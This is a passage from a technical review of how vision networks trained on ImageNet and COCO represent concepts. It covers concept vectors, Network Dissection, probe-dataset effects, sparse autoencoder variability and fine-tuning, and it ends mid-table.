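An earlier experiment found little difference between people who appear at different sizes in a picture. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, looked for concepts of legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and in Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO. She estimated how tall each person appears from labelled points such as shoulders and ankles, and sorted the people into far, middle and close groups. The estimated height was 20% to 38% of the picture's size in the far group and 71% to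 133% in the close group, where it can exceed 100% because part of the body may be outside the frame.

Schwalbe fitted concept vectors to body parts of all sizes and tested them on each size group separately. The differences in IoU were no larger than she expected, given that IoU penalises errors on small objects more heavily. She concluded that all three networks represent body parts mostly in the same way at different sizes.

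The result doesn't directly contradict the three groups of cars. Schwalbe's far group leaves out very small people, and her concepts are body parts instead of whole objects. The two experiments also measure different things, since one vector may detect legs at every distance even if the best vector for each picture varies with distance. But her result does show that ImageNet classifiers, as well as a COCO detector, can have useful features in common for near and distant objects.

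Mikriukov and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a network loses when one vector represents a whole category. The table shows the average IoU on COCO for the DETR layer in which they found the three groups of cars, and for EfficientNet's last tested layer.

| Vector used to predict the mask | DETR | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|
| fitted to the same picture | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| average of the best-matching cluster | 0.61 | 0.54 |
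| Net2Vec, fitted to all pictures | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| average of all local concept vectors | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| single best unit | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In DETR, the separate vectors are clearly more accurate than a single Net2Vec vector, as expected if the categories contain sub-concepts. In EfficientNet they are hardly more accurate, so a single vector may be enough for most of what that layer can show. However, the comparison favors the cluster averages over Net2Vec because the researchers choose the cluster that best matches each picture.

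EfficientNet's local concept vectors may also be less accurate than they could be. For people, the individually fitted vectors reached only 0.57 and the cluster averages 0.60, even though a vector fitted to one picture should match that picture at least as well as an average over many. The fitting doesn't always find the best weights, and Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that their loss can lead to poor solutions. The small difference in EfficientNet is therefore not good evidence that it lacks sub-concepts.

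### How well the networks separate categories

If training on COCO produced more distinct concepts for everyday objects, the detectors should separate people, vehicles and animals better than the classifiers do. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this by clustering the vectors of all categories together and measuring each cluster's *purity*, the share of its vectors that belong to its most common category. A cluster of seven cat vectors and three dog vectors has a purity of 0.7. A layer's purity is the average over its clusters, weighted by their size.

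For this test, the researchers cut the tree using a fixed rule. Starting at the top, they accepted a branch as a cluster if its purity was above 0.8 or it contained less than 5% of the vectors, and otherwise split it. They repeated the procedure 50 times with random samples of the pictures.

They also used the vectors for retrieval. For each of the 3,212 COCO masks, they ranked all other vectors by distance and checked whether the nearest ones belonged to the same category. The score, mean average precision, is higher when matching vectors come early in the ranking. Unlike purity, it tests a vector's immediate neighbours instead of large clusters.

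The table shows the results for the best of the two or three layers tested in each network. Both retrieval columns are for COCO.

| Network | Trained on | Purity, COCO | Purity, VOC | Retrieval, top 5 | Retrieval, top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIN | ImageNet-1k | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| DETR | COCO | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet | ImageNet-1k | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
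| ViT | ImageNet-1k | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| YOLOv5 | COCO | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet-1k | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Ranking the networks by purity does not separate the ImageNet classifiers from the COCO detectors. On COCO images, ImageNet classifiers have both the highest and the lowest purity. The four classifiers average 0.46, as do the two detectors. On VOC, the detectors average 0.62 and the classifiers 0.58, but SWIN is again highest and MobileNetV3 lowest.

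MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are small convolutional classifiers of almost the same size, trained on the same dataset, yet their purity differs by 0.17 on COCO and 0.22 on VOC. Size alone doesn't explain the order of the networks either, since ViT is by far the largest and comes fourth on COCO. The middle four networks on COCO differ by at most 0.05, so their exact order means little.

The detectors do somewhat better in retrieval. DETR has the highest score for the five nearest vectors and YOLOv5 the third highest, although SWIN scores slightly higher than DETR for the nearest 40. EfficientNet is described as the worst model in the captions of the study's example pictures, but it scores well above MobileNetV3 in the detailed results.

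The retrieval scores also differ by object type. The next table gives the scores for the five nearest vectors in the same layers as before.

| Network | People | Vehicles | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SWIN | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| ViT | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Both detectors score higher than every classifier on people. On animals, SWIN has the highest score and EfficientNet scores higher than YOLOv5. The average gap between detectors and classifiers is about 0.18 for people, 0.13 for vehicles and 0.08 for animals. This pattern is consistent with the view that training data determine which concepts a network learns, since COCO labels people in many images, while ImageNet-1k has very few classes for people and many for animals.

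With only two detectors, the pattern could be due to chance or to the architectures. It is still more informative than the overall ranking, because whatever makes MobileNetV3 weak in general affects all three types of object. It also suggests that a single score for a network can hide a dataset effect limited to certain categories.

Neither measure shows how a network represents a category. SWIN and DETR could both form pure clusters for cars using quite different features, so their similar scores don't contradict the difference in how classifiers and detectors group near and distant cars.

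### Last layers in classifiers, earlier layers in detectors

The ranking depends on the layer. This table shows purity on COCO for each layer that Mikriukov and colleagues tested, in order of depth. They tested only two SWIN layers because the method often failed in earlier ones.

| Network | Middle layer | Deeper layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
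| ViT | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| SWIN | not tested | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| DETR | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

In all four classifiers, purity is highest in the last layer. In both detectors, it peaks in a deep layer and falls in later ones. DETR's purity is highest in the second of the six encoder blocks that follow its backbone, and less than half as high in the sixth. The overall retrieval scores peak in the same layers.

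COCO detectors and ImageNet classifiers differ mainly in where in the network they separate categories. Comparing only their last layers would have made the detectors look worse at this than most of the classifiers. DETR would have ranked last instead of second, and YOLOv5 would have been almost level with MobileNetV3.

The difference in tasks is a plausible explanation. A classifier's last layers lead directly to the class scores, so training rewards separating categories there. A detector's last layers also have to help place boxes and distinguish one car from another, which could make the vectors for different cars less alike. For DETR, Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that the first encoder blocks do most of the general processing and the later ones specialise in particular detections. They note that the original DETR experiments also found diminishing accuracy gains from additional blocks.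 They didn't test the explanation by changing the network.

The classifiers' last layers are the best at separating categories but not at outlining objects. From the first to the last of the three ViT layers tested, purity rises from 0.25 to 0.45, but the average IoU of the local concept vectors on COCO falls from 0.66 to 0.52. The researchers suggest that classification doesn't require exact positions, and that networks trained on ImageNet-1k may ignore small features in their deeper layers.

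ViT's IoU also falls on the capybara photographs, from 0.86 to 0.75, even though they mostly show large animals in simple scenes. This drop is not much smaller than the one on COCO, so most of the loss probably has nothing to do with small objects.

### Categories that the networks confuse

Mikriukov and colleagues also calculated a separation score for each category, because purity doesn't show which categories are hard to tell apart. The score is the smallest distance between a vector in the category and a vector in any other category, divided by the average distance between vectors within the category. A low score means that at least one of the category's vectors lies very close to a vector from another category.

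All six networks had low separation between cars, trucks and buses, between buses and trains, and between cats and dogs. Other confusions occurred only in some networks:

| Confused categories | Networks | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| sheep and horse | EfficientNet, SWIN | similar appearance |
| boat and elephant | EfficientNet, SWIN, MobileNetV3 | water in the background |
| person and horse | EfficientNet, MobileNetV3, DETR | often in the same picture |

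The confusions common to all six networks may come from the probe images, so they don't necessarily show that networks learn the same concepts from different data. Mikriukov and colleagues found objects in COCO labelled both as a car and as a truck, with almost identical masks. Any network will produce nearly the same vector for both masks, and because the separation score uses the closest pair, one such error is enough to make the score low. COCO's "truck" category also includes vans, pickups and large lorries, some of which look more like cars than like each other.

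The confusion of boats with elephants occurred in three classifiers and neither detector. Elephants standing in or near water may have vectors similar to those of boats because the same units separate both from the water. This resembles the use of palm trees to recognise oxen, but it doesn't show that the classifiers use water to identify elephants, because the method builds the contrast with the background into every vector regardless of what the network uses to recognise objects.

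The separation scores of individual categories vary a good deal between networks with the same training set. A selection:

| Category | YOLOv5 | DETR | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet | ViT | SWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| truck | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| dog | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| cow | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
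| elephant | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| zebra | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| capybara | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

YOLOv5 and DETR were both trained on COCO, but DETR's score for cows is more than four times YOLOv5's and about the same as MobileNetV3's. The scores for elephants differ in a similar way. Whether a network is a COCO detector is a poor predictor of how well it separates these animals.

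DETR has the highest score for dogs, although it learned a single label for all of them, and no classifier scores higher than YOLOv5. This is also unexpected, because learning to distinguish 120 breeds might have helped the classifiers keep dogs well apart from other animals. The measure depends on the closest pair, so one unusual picture could be responsible, and the scores are only weak evidence that ImageNet's dog pictures have no effect. They do show that having many units for dogs doesn't guarantee a clear boundary around the category.

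### Capybaras

The capybara photographs test how the networks represent an animal that neither dataset has a label for. In all six networks, local concept vectors could outline capybaras accurately, with an average IoU of 0.84 or more in each network's best layer. The IoU was lower on COCO images, and Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the difference to the capybara photographs being simple close-ups.

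A vector that contrasts brown fur with grass would be enough to produce such masks, even without a concept for capybaras. The clusters suggest something similar, since capybaras mostly ended up among the other animals and sometimes mixed with bears, which are usually brown in COCO's pictures. A network trained on either dataset can thus represent an unfamiliar animal with features it learned from familiar ones.

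The vectors also contain information about the surroundings. When the researchers searched DETR's vectors for the nearest matches to a capybara with a person behind it, they found other pictures of capybaras with people.

The separation scores for capybaras are high, and well above the score for dogs in every network. But all the capybara photographs come from a separate collection, so their style may help separate them from COCO's animals. A fairer test would use capybaras in crowded scenes like those in COCO.

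ImageNet-1k includes beavers, marmots and guinea pigs, while COCO has no rodent category. If the training data determines how well a network separates capybaras from other things, the classifiers should do better than the detectors. Three of them do have higher separation scores than either detector, although MobileNetV3 is only 0.05 ahead of DETR. ViT, trained on the same ImageNet-1k images, scores well below DETR.

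## How the choice of probe images and method changes the answer

The capybaras may have stood apart from COCO's animals partly because of the style of their photographs. A similar doubt applies to every result about concepts, because researchers can only observe a network's concepts through a set of labelled images and a method that matches activations to the labels. A reported difference between two networks can therefore come from the images or the method.

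### One network, two probe datasets

Researchers can test how much the probe images matter by changing them while keeping the network fixed. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a ResNet18 trained to recognise the 365 scene types of Places. They looked for concepts in the network once with the 19,733 images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal. Both datasets belong to Broden, the collection made for Network Dissection, and have labels for objects and their parts.

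They used three methods. The first predicts the network's answer from the list of objects labelled in a picture. It gives each object a weight, with a penalty that keeps the number of weights small, and the objects with the largest weights serve as the explanation. The two probe datasets often gave very different explanations for the same scene:

| Scene | Main concepts with ADE20k | Main concepts with Pascal |
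|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why the Pascal results, taken alone, suggest that dogs matter to how this network recognises cornfields. The pictures also differ in how much of a scene they show. Pascal's bedrooms tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

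The second method was Network Dissection, applied to the units just before the output. For 123 units, both datasets produced a concept above the usual IoU threshold of 0.04. About half of these units received very different labels from the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 such units (49%) in their main text but list 69 (56%) in the appendix.

Unit 47 is one of them. Its label is "pool table" with ADE20k and "airplane" with Pascal:

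| Probe dataset | IoU with "pool table" | IoU with "airplane" |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20k | 0.135 | 0.000 |
| Pascal | 0.002 | 0.079 |

Either result would look convincing by itself, because the pool table score is more than three times the threshold and the airplane score is almost twice the threshold.

A likely reason is that Network Dissection counts only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations on the probe images as a response. Suppose a unit's activation is about 10 on pool tables, 6 on airplanes and below 3 on everything else. In a probe set with a million positions, the top 0.5% is 5,000 positions. If pool tables cover 6,000 positions, they take up all 5,000, and Network Dissection labels the unit a pool-table unit. If the set has no pool tables but airplanes cover 6,000 positions, it labels the same unit an airplane unit. Neither label fully describes the unit, which activates more on both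 objects than on anything else.

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the relabelled units respond to two concepts. Both concepts scored above 0.04 on the same probe dataset for only 7 of the 69 units, so they rejected this explanation. Their check is weaker than it looks, because the two datasets sometimes use different names for the same thing. Several other units are labelled "plane" with ADE20k and "airplane" with Pascal, so unit 47's score of zero for "airplane" on ADE20k may only mean that ADE20k has no label with that name. The same problem affects "bus" and "train", which ADE20k calls "autobus" and "railroad train". These three names account for 18 of the 69 relabelled units, and all 18 score about zero for them on ADE20k. Unit 47 may well respond to both pool tables and airplanes, though its label did change, since "plane" would have replaced "pool table" on ADE20k if it had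 matched better.

For the third method, the team fitted two TCAV-style concept vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal. The vectors worked well on the dataset they came from, with an average AUC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, averaged 0.087, or an angle of about 85 degrees. The most similar pair was for "ceiling", at 0.267. The similarity was 0.147 for "car" and −0.009 for "sofa".

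Despite these figures, the vectors may identify sofas in mostly the same pictures. The activations of many units in an ordinary layer rise and fall together, so different weightings can pick out much the same pictures. Applying the ADE20k vector to Pascal's sofas would test this directly. Comparing vectors fitted to two halves of ADE20k would also show how much the direction varies when the kind of picture stays the same.

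The experiment covers only one scene classifier, so the share of relabelled units may differ in an ImageNet classifier or a COCO detector. But the network, its weights and the methods stayed the same throughout, so the differences came from the probe datasets and their labels. A researcher who probed two identical networks, one with ADE20k and the other with Pascal, could therefore find different labels for half of the shared concept units.

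### Pictures that suit one network better

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise researchers to choose probe images that resemble the network's training images. They suggest measuring the fit by replacing the network's last layer and training the new layer, on the probe images, to reproduce the original network's answers. In their tests, the new layer matched 75.7% of the answers on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with pictures from its own dataset, the figure was 89.3%. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of a network's behaviour the probe images can explain.

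It is hard to choose probe images that suit two networks trained on different images. COCO images are familiar to a COCO detector and unfamiliar to an ImageNet classifier, while pictures of single, centred objects are closer to what the classifier has seen. Mikriukov and colleagues measured the purity of the concept clusters on COCO and PASCAL VOC, but both sets consist mainly of scenes. Some of the detectors' advantage in grouping people could therefore come from the choice of probe images.

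Suppose a COCO-trained detector's concept vectors outline cars with an IoU of 0.6 on COCO scenes and 0.5 on ImageNet pictures, while an ImageNet-trained classifier's vectors score 0.5 on COCO and 0.6 on ImageNet. A study that used only one of these datasets would rank the network trained on it first. Using both would show that each network does better on its own kind of picture. If the detector did better on both, familiarity with the images would be a less likely explanation for its lead. Researchers would need to add masks to the ImageNet pictures before running this test.

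The probe labels also limit what a study can find. COCO has no labels for dog breeds, so a terrier unit can't receive the right name and might not even count as a dog unit. If terriers make up 3% of the labelled dog area and the unit's mask covers exactly that part, its IoU with "dog" is 0.03, which is below the threshold. Probing with COCO's labels would hide the fine distinctions that ImageNet-1k's 120 dog breeds are likely to produce, and the classifier would seem to have fewer concepts than it does.

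Some labelled concepts are also poor explanations because a network's features barely represent them. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict Broden's concepts from the features of an ImageNet ResNet18. They scored the classifiers with a version of average precision adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. In one explanation of "bathroom", all five concepts, including toilet, shower and bathtub, were harder to predict than "bathroom" itself. If the network recognised bathrooms by first finding toilets, toilets should be easier to predict than bathrooms. The explanation may instead reflect how often toilets and bathrooms appear together.

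### Axes that respond to look-alikes

A different problem arises when the probe images contain a concept that is missing from the network's training images. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, came across it while building networks with named units. Their module replaces one of a network's normalisation layers and works in two steps:

1. Subtract the average activations and transform the rest so that the layer's outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is called *whitening*.
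2. Rotate the result so that pictures of each chosen concept produce high activations on an axis reserved for that concept.

Training alternates between the network's main task and the rotation. Chen and colleagues used networks that classify Places365 scenes, and took their concept pictures from COCO by cropping objects to their bounding boxes. They then checked which Places365 pictures activated each axis most strongly.

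In a deep layer of a ResNet18, the pictures usually matched the name of the axis. But when the scene dataset had no pictures of a concept, its axis responded to similar-looking things instead. The "bench" axis responded to slats and wood textures, and the "umbrella" axis to tents.

The axis might still respond more strongly to a real bench. The image collection contained no benches, so the highest activations had to come from pictures of something else. Similarly, airplanes could rank highest for unit 47 if Pascal has few pool tables. A concept vector for capybaras might also respond mainly to brown fur. To distinguish capybaras from brown fur, a researcher would have to include other animals with brown fur among the negative examples.

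The answer also depends on the layer. In the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and a picture of a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. The order reversed in deeper layers. Someone comparing an early layer of one network with a late layer of another could therefore find different concepts under the same name.

Adding the named axes hardly changed the networks' accuracy. After one more pass through the training images, ResNet18 went from 54.5% to 53.9% and ResNet50 from 54.7% to 54.9%. So two networks can be about equally good at a task even if only one has axes that match concepts.

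### Rotating a layer at random

When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer, single units no longer matched 80% of the concepts they had matched before.

A small example shows how a layer can lose a concept unit without losing the concept. Suppose that a layer has a wheel unit and a fur unit. A car activates them at 1 and 0, and a dog at 0 and 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the layer gives:

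| | Car | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| First new unit: 0.71 × wheel + 0.71 × fur | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Second new unit: 0.71 × fur − 0.71 × wheel | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.71 × (first − second) | 1 | 0 |

Neither new unit picks out wheels. But the last row, a weighted combination of the two, is the original wheel unit again.

If f(x) is the layer's output for image x, g is the rest of the network and Q is the rotation, the rotated layer produces Qf(x). The later layers can undo the rotation by applying Qᵀ, and since g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), the network's output stays the same. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated layer without being given the reverse rotation. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, kept everything up to the last convolutional layer fixed, and retrained the layers above it from random weights. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original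 units and to 51.7% with the rotated units.

The rotated layer had far fewer concept units but was almost as useful for recognising scenes. Counts of concept units therefore measure how well concepts line up with single units, not whether the layer contains the information.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. Both networks lost concept units, but the Places network lost more, which the researchers attributed to its having more to begin with. The rotation therefore narrowed the gap between the two, so at least part of the Places network's lead seems to depend on how concepts align with individual units.

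Concept vectors can make results depend less on how a network lines up concepts with individual units, but some methods are better suited to this than others. TCAV fits a linear classifier to a layer's activations, so if the activations are rotated, the concept vector can rotate with them. Net2Vec reduces each unit's activations to "above threshold" or "below threshold" before combining units, which discards information it would need to undo a rotation exactly. Its results can therefore still depend partly on how the concepts line up with the units.

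### Different features from the same activations

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid several of these problems because they don't need a list of concepts or a match with single units, but their results depend on their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the starting weights. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They also found this dependence on starting weights in several layers of three language models. TopK autoencoders, a common modern design that fixes the number of active features, varied more than an older type that penalises total activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list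 of what the model uses.

Vision models show similar variation. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained six types of sparse autoencoder on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, using ImageNet pictures, and on two language models. They trained each autoencoder three times, matched the features between runs, and calculated the cosine similarity of each matched pair.

They also propose a new method, ConSDL, that varies less. An ordinary sparse autoencoder estimates the active features in one quick pass. ConSDL searches for the best combination separately for every input, by solving

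minimise ½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0

where x holds the model's activations, each column of W is the direction of one feature, a lists how active each feature is, and b is a constant offset. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most features inactive. ConSDL then corrects the sizes of the active features and updates the dictionary, with a penalty for features that duplicate each other.

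Across all four models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84 for ConSDL, about 18% higher than the average for the six older types. For CLIP with a dictionary of 12,288 features, about 9,000 ConSDL features had a similarity above 0.7 across runs, compared with about 4,000 for the older type that penalises activity. About a quarter of the ConSDL features therefore still had no close match.

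A highly consistent method may still find the wrong features, because it could make the same mistake in every run. Choi and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. Methods that gave more consistent results across runs generally recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for the feature directions. Recovery by the older methods fell sharply when the dictionary was large or when some features were much rarer than others. Autoencoders may therefore be less reliable on a dataset whose objects are more unevenly distributed, for reasons unrelated to the network.

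The number of features found for a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. A small ConSDL dictionary for CLIP had one feature for golden retrievers, while a dictionary four times as large had six, covering details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. A researcher who found six retriever features in an ImageNet classifier and one in a COCO detector would need to check that both dictionaries were the same size before attributing the difference to ImageNet's dog breeds.

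### Checking autoencoder features against human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether these features correspond to concepts. For each concept, they find the feature whose activating images best match those labelled with the concept. They then set aside the images that feature covers, find the feature that best matches the rest, and repeat until another feature no longer improves the match. A concept such as "striped belly" can therefore correspond to two features, one for stripes and one for bellies.

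A large dictionary has more features, so some will match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Most unit counts and feature lists lack such a chance baseline.

They also made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one respect, based on COCO's objects and on bird photographs. If only a bird's belly changes, from plain to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. A feature that had matched "striped" only because striped birds tend to sit on branches wouldn't respond to the change.

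In autoencoders for CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these controlled changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries. A study of ImageNet and COCO networks could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it scores the match to labels or the response to controlled changes.

### Controls for a fair comparison

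A difference between networks trained on different datasets is evidence of a dataset effect only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs on the same dataset. If two autoencoders trained on the same ImageNet classifier share only 30% of their features, then a 30% overlap between a classifier and a COCO detector is no evidence that their concepts differ. Retrained networks vary too, but in the AlexNet experiments the individual units varied much more than the number of concept units. Researchers therefore need to estimate the variation for the measure they use.

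A comparison of concepts learned from ImageNet-1k and COCO would need the following controls:

1. Use the same architecture and task for both datasets where possible, and start every network from random weights. Otherwise, record what else differs.
2. Train at least three networks on each dataset, and repeat any method that has a random element on each network. Three networks per dataset give three pairs within each dataset and nine pairs between them. The differences between datasets should be clearly larger than those within either one.
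3. Probe every network with both crowded scenes and pictures of single objects, and report the results separately.
4. Use the same label names in both probe sets, with similar numbers of examples and a similar range of object sizes. Include concepts that only one training set labels, such as dog breeds.
5. Report several of the best matches for each unit, so that a pool-table unit that also responds to airplanes is visible as such.
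6. Measure concepts with combinations of units as well as with single units. If only the single-unit result differs, the networks may differ mainly in alignment.
7. Compare several layers of each network, and keep thresholds, dictionary sizes and the number of active features the same.
8. Measure the chance level with untrained networks, untrained autoencoders and shuffled labels.
9. Add, remove or replace one object in a picture and check that the supposed concept responds, including to look-alikes that should leave it inactive.

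Mikriukov and colleagues' comparison of four classifiers and two detectors meets some of these conditions, such as testing more than one layer of each network. But they examined only one trained copy of each, and repeating the clustering on random samples of the pictures can't show how much a second copy would differ.

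## Which concepts survive fine-tuning on another dataset

Two networks trained separately on the same images divide their concepts among units differently, which makes it hard to tell which units correspond. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because unit 15 of a layer is the same unit before and after. Researchers can fine-tune the network on another dataset and check whether the unit still responds to the same thing. The network also starts fine-tuning with everything it learned from the first dataset, so the test shows how far that dataset's concepts persist when training no longer rewards them.

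### AlexNet moved between ImageNet and Places

Zhou and colleagues tested this in both directions in the longer account of Network Dissection. They fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to recognise the scenes of Places365, and one trained on Places365 to recognise the objects of ImageNet. At several points during fine-tuning, they used Broden to label the 256 units of the last convolutional layer.

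| | ImageNet to Places | Places to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Units with the same concept before and after | 139 (54%) | 135 (53%) |
| Units with a different concept | 117 | 121 |
| Number of distinct object concepts with a unit | fell at first, then kept rising | fell slowly |

When the network was fine-tuned from ImageNet to Places, 117 units changed concept, and most of them switched to one that looks similar. The new concept had a similar shape for 47 units, a similar texture for 31 and a similar colour for 18. Another 13 switched to a similar type of object, and only 8 showed no clear pattern.

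One unit responded to white dogs before fine-tuning and to waterfalls afterwards. During fine-tuning, its best label changed to "white" and then "crystalline", so it may have kept responding to pale, bright surfaces. Two other dog units began responding to horses and cows, which often appear in Places categories such as "pasture" and "corral". When fine-tuning went in the other direction, several units became dog units, including one that had responded to hair.

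Fewer than 117 units may have really changed concept. The kept and changed units add up to all 256, so the comparison seems to include units that match no concept well. If "dog" and "horse" fit such a unit almost equally badly, a tiny change in its activations can switch the label. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how many labels change when an AlexNet simply trains for longer on ImageNet. They also gave no chance level for the similarities, although two unrelated concepts may well share a colour or texture.

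Still, about half of the units kept the same label, even though there were more than a thousand possible labels. Units at the same position in two separately trained networks would rarely share a label, so the starting weights had a lasting effect.

If the training images decide the concepts, fine-tuning should replace concepts useful for the old dataset with ones useful for the new one. The examples fit this well. So do the object counts, which moved in the direction one would expect from networks trained from scratch, where Places usually produces more object units than ImageNet. If networks converge on the same concepts, most units should keep their concepts, which would be useful for both datasets, and about half did. If task and architecture matter most, the concepts should also change little, since both networks were classifiers with the same architecture. That prediction is less clear,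 though, because one could count the new list of classes as part of the task.

The data view best explains the direction of the changes. The units that stayed the same are harder to interpret. Some may have kept their concepts because those concepts are also useful for Places, as the convergence view predicts. Others may be left over from ImageNet because changing them would have done little to reduce the training loss. The published totals don't separate these two cases, but a Places network trained from scratch could help. If it also had a unit for grass, that would show the concept is useful for Places, whereas a terrier unit found only in the fine-tuned network would probably be left over from ImageNet.

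Any units left over from pretraining did little harm to accuracy. The fine-tuned networks were almost as accurate as networks trained from scratch on the same data, and they reached their final accuracy sooner.

### Fine-tuning on birds and blood cells

Newer networks also shift towards the concepts of the second dataset, but by very different amounts. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three vision transformers on photographs of 200 bird species and, separately, on microscope images of eight types of blood cell. The transformers were DINOv2, CLIP and one trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The researchers labelled units with CLIP-Dissect and kept only those that matched their label better than the average unit in the same layer.

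After fine-tuning, the late layers had units for fewer distinct concepts. With fine-tuning on blood cells, the share of units for colours and textures rose, while the shares for objects, activities, and animals and plants fell. With fine-tuning on birds, the share for colours rose, but the share for animals and plants rose only slightly on average.

The models behind that average differed greatly. CLIP's late layers shifted strongly towards animals and plants, while DINOv2 hardly changed. DINOv2 was nevertheless the most accurate on birds, at 87%, compared with 84% for the ImageNet-21k model and 80% for CLIP. DINOv2 and CLIP had the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so that setting doesn't explain the difference. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 already had suitable features for birds. If so, how much fine-tuning changes a network's concepts depends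 on what the network didn't learn in its first training.

The results for blood cells are less certain because the probe images came from ImageNet and Broden, which contain ordinary photographs. A unit that had learned to respond to one type of blood cell would get its label from those photographs, and the label might be "purple". Part of the shift towards colours could therefore come from the choice of probe images.

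### COCO detectors with and without ImageNet

Researchers can find out what ImageNet pre-training contributes to a COCO detector by training the detector without it. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained the same detector on COCO from ImageNet weights and from random weights. They used Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects as well as drawing boxes around them, with a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbone.

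He and colleagues made only two changes to the usual training procedure. Detectors train on large images, so only a few fit in memory at once, and batch normalisation works badly with so few. They replaced it with versions that work better with small batches, both for networks starting from random weights and for those pre-trained on ImageNet. They also trained for longer, because a network starting from random weights first has to learn the edges and textures it would otherwise have learned from ImageNet.

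The table shows average precision (AP) on COCO's 5,000 validation images after training on about 118,000 images.

| Training steps on COCO | ResNet50, random start | ResNet50, ImageNet start | ResNet-101, random start | ResNet-101, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
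| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

With 180,000 training steps on COCO, a detector pre-trained on ImageNet leads one trained from random weights by more than three points. With 540,000 steps, the randomly initialized detector is level or slightly ahead. The longer schedule is fair because the pre-trained detector has already seen 1.28 million ImageNet pictures about a hundred times. ImageNet training plus a typical COCO schedule processes an estimated 9.4 trillion pixels, compared with an estimated 9.1 trillion for a long COCO schedule alone.

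He and colleagues then reduced the number of COCO training images. They chose the training settings that worked best for the network pre-trained on ImageNet and reused them for the randomly initialized network, which favours the pre-trained one.

| COCO training images | Random start | ImageNet start |
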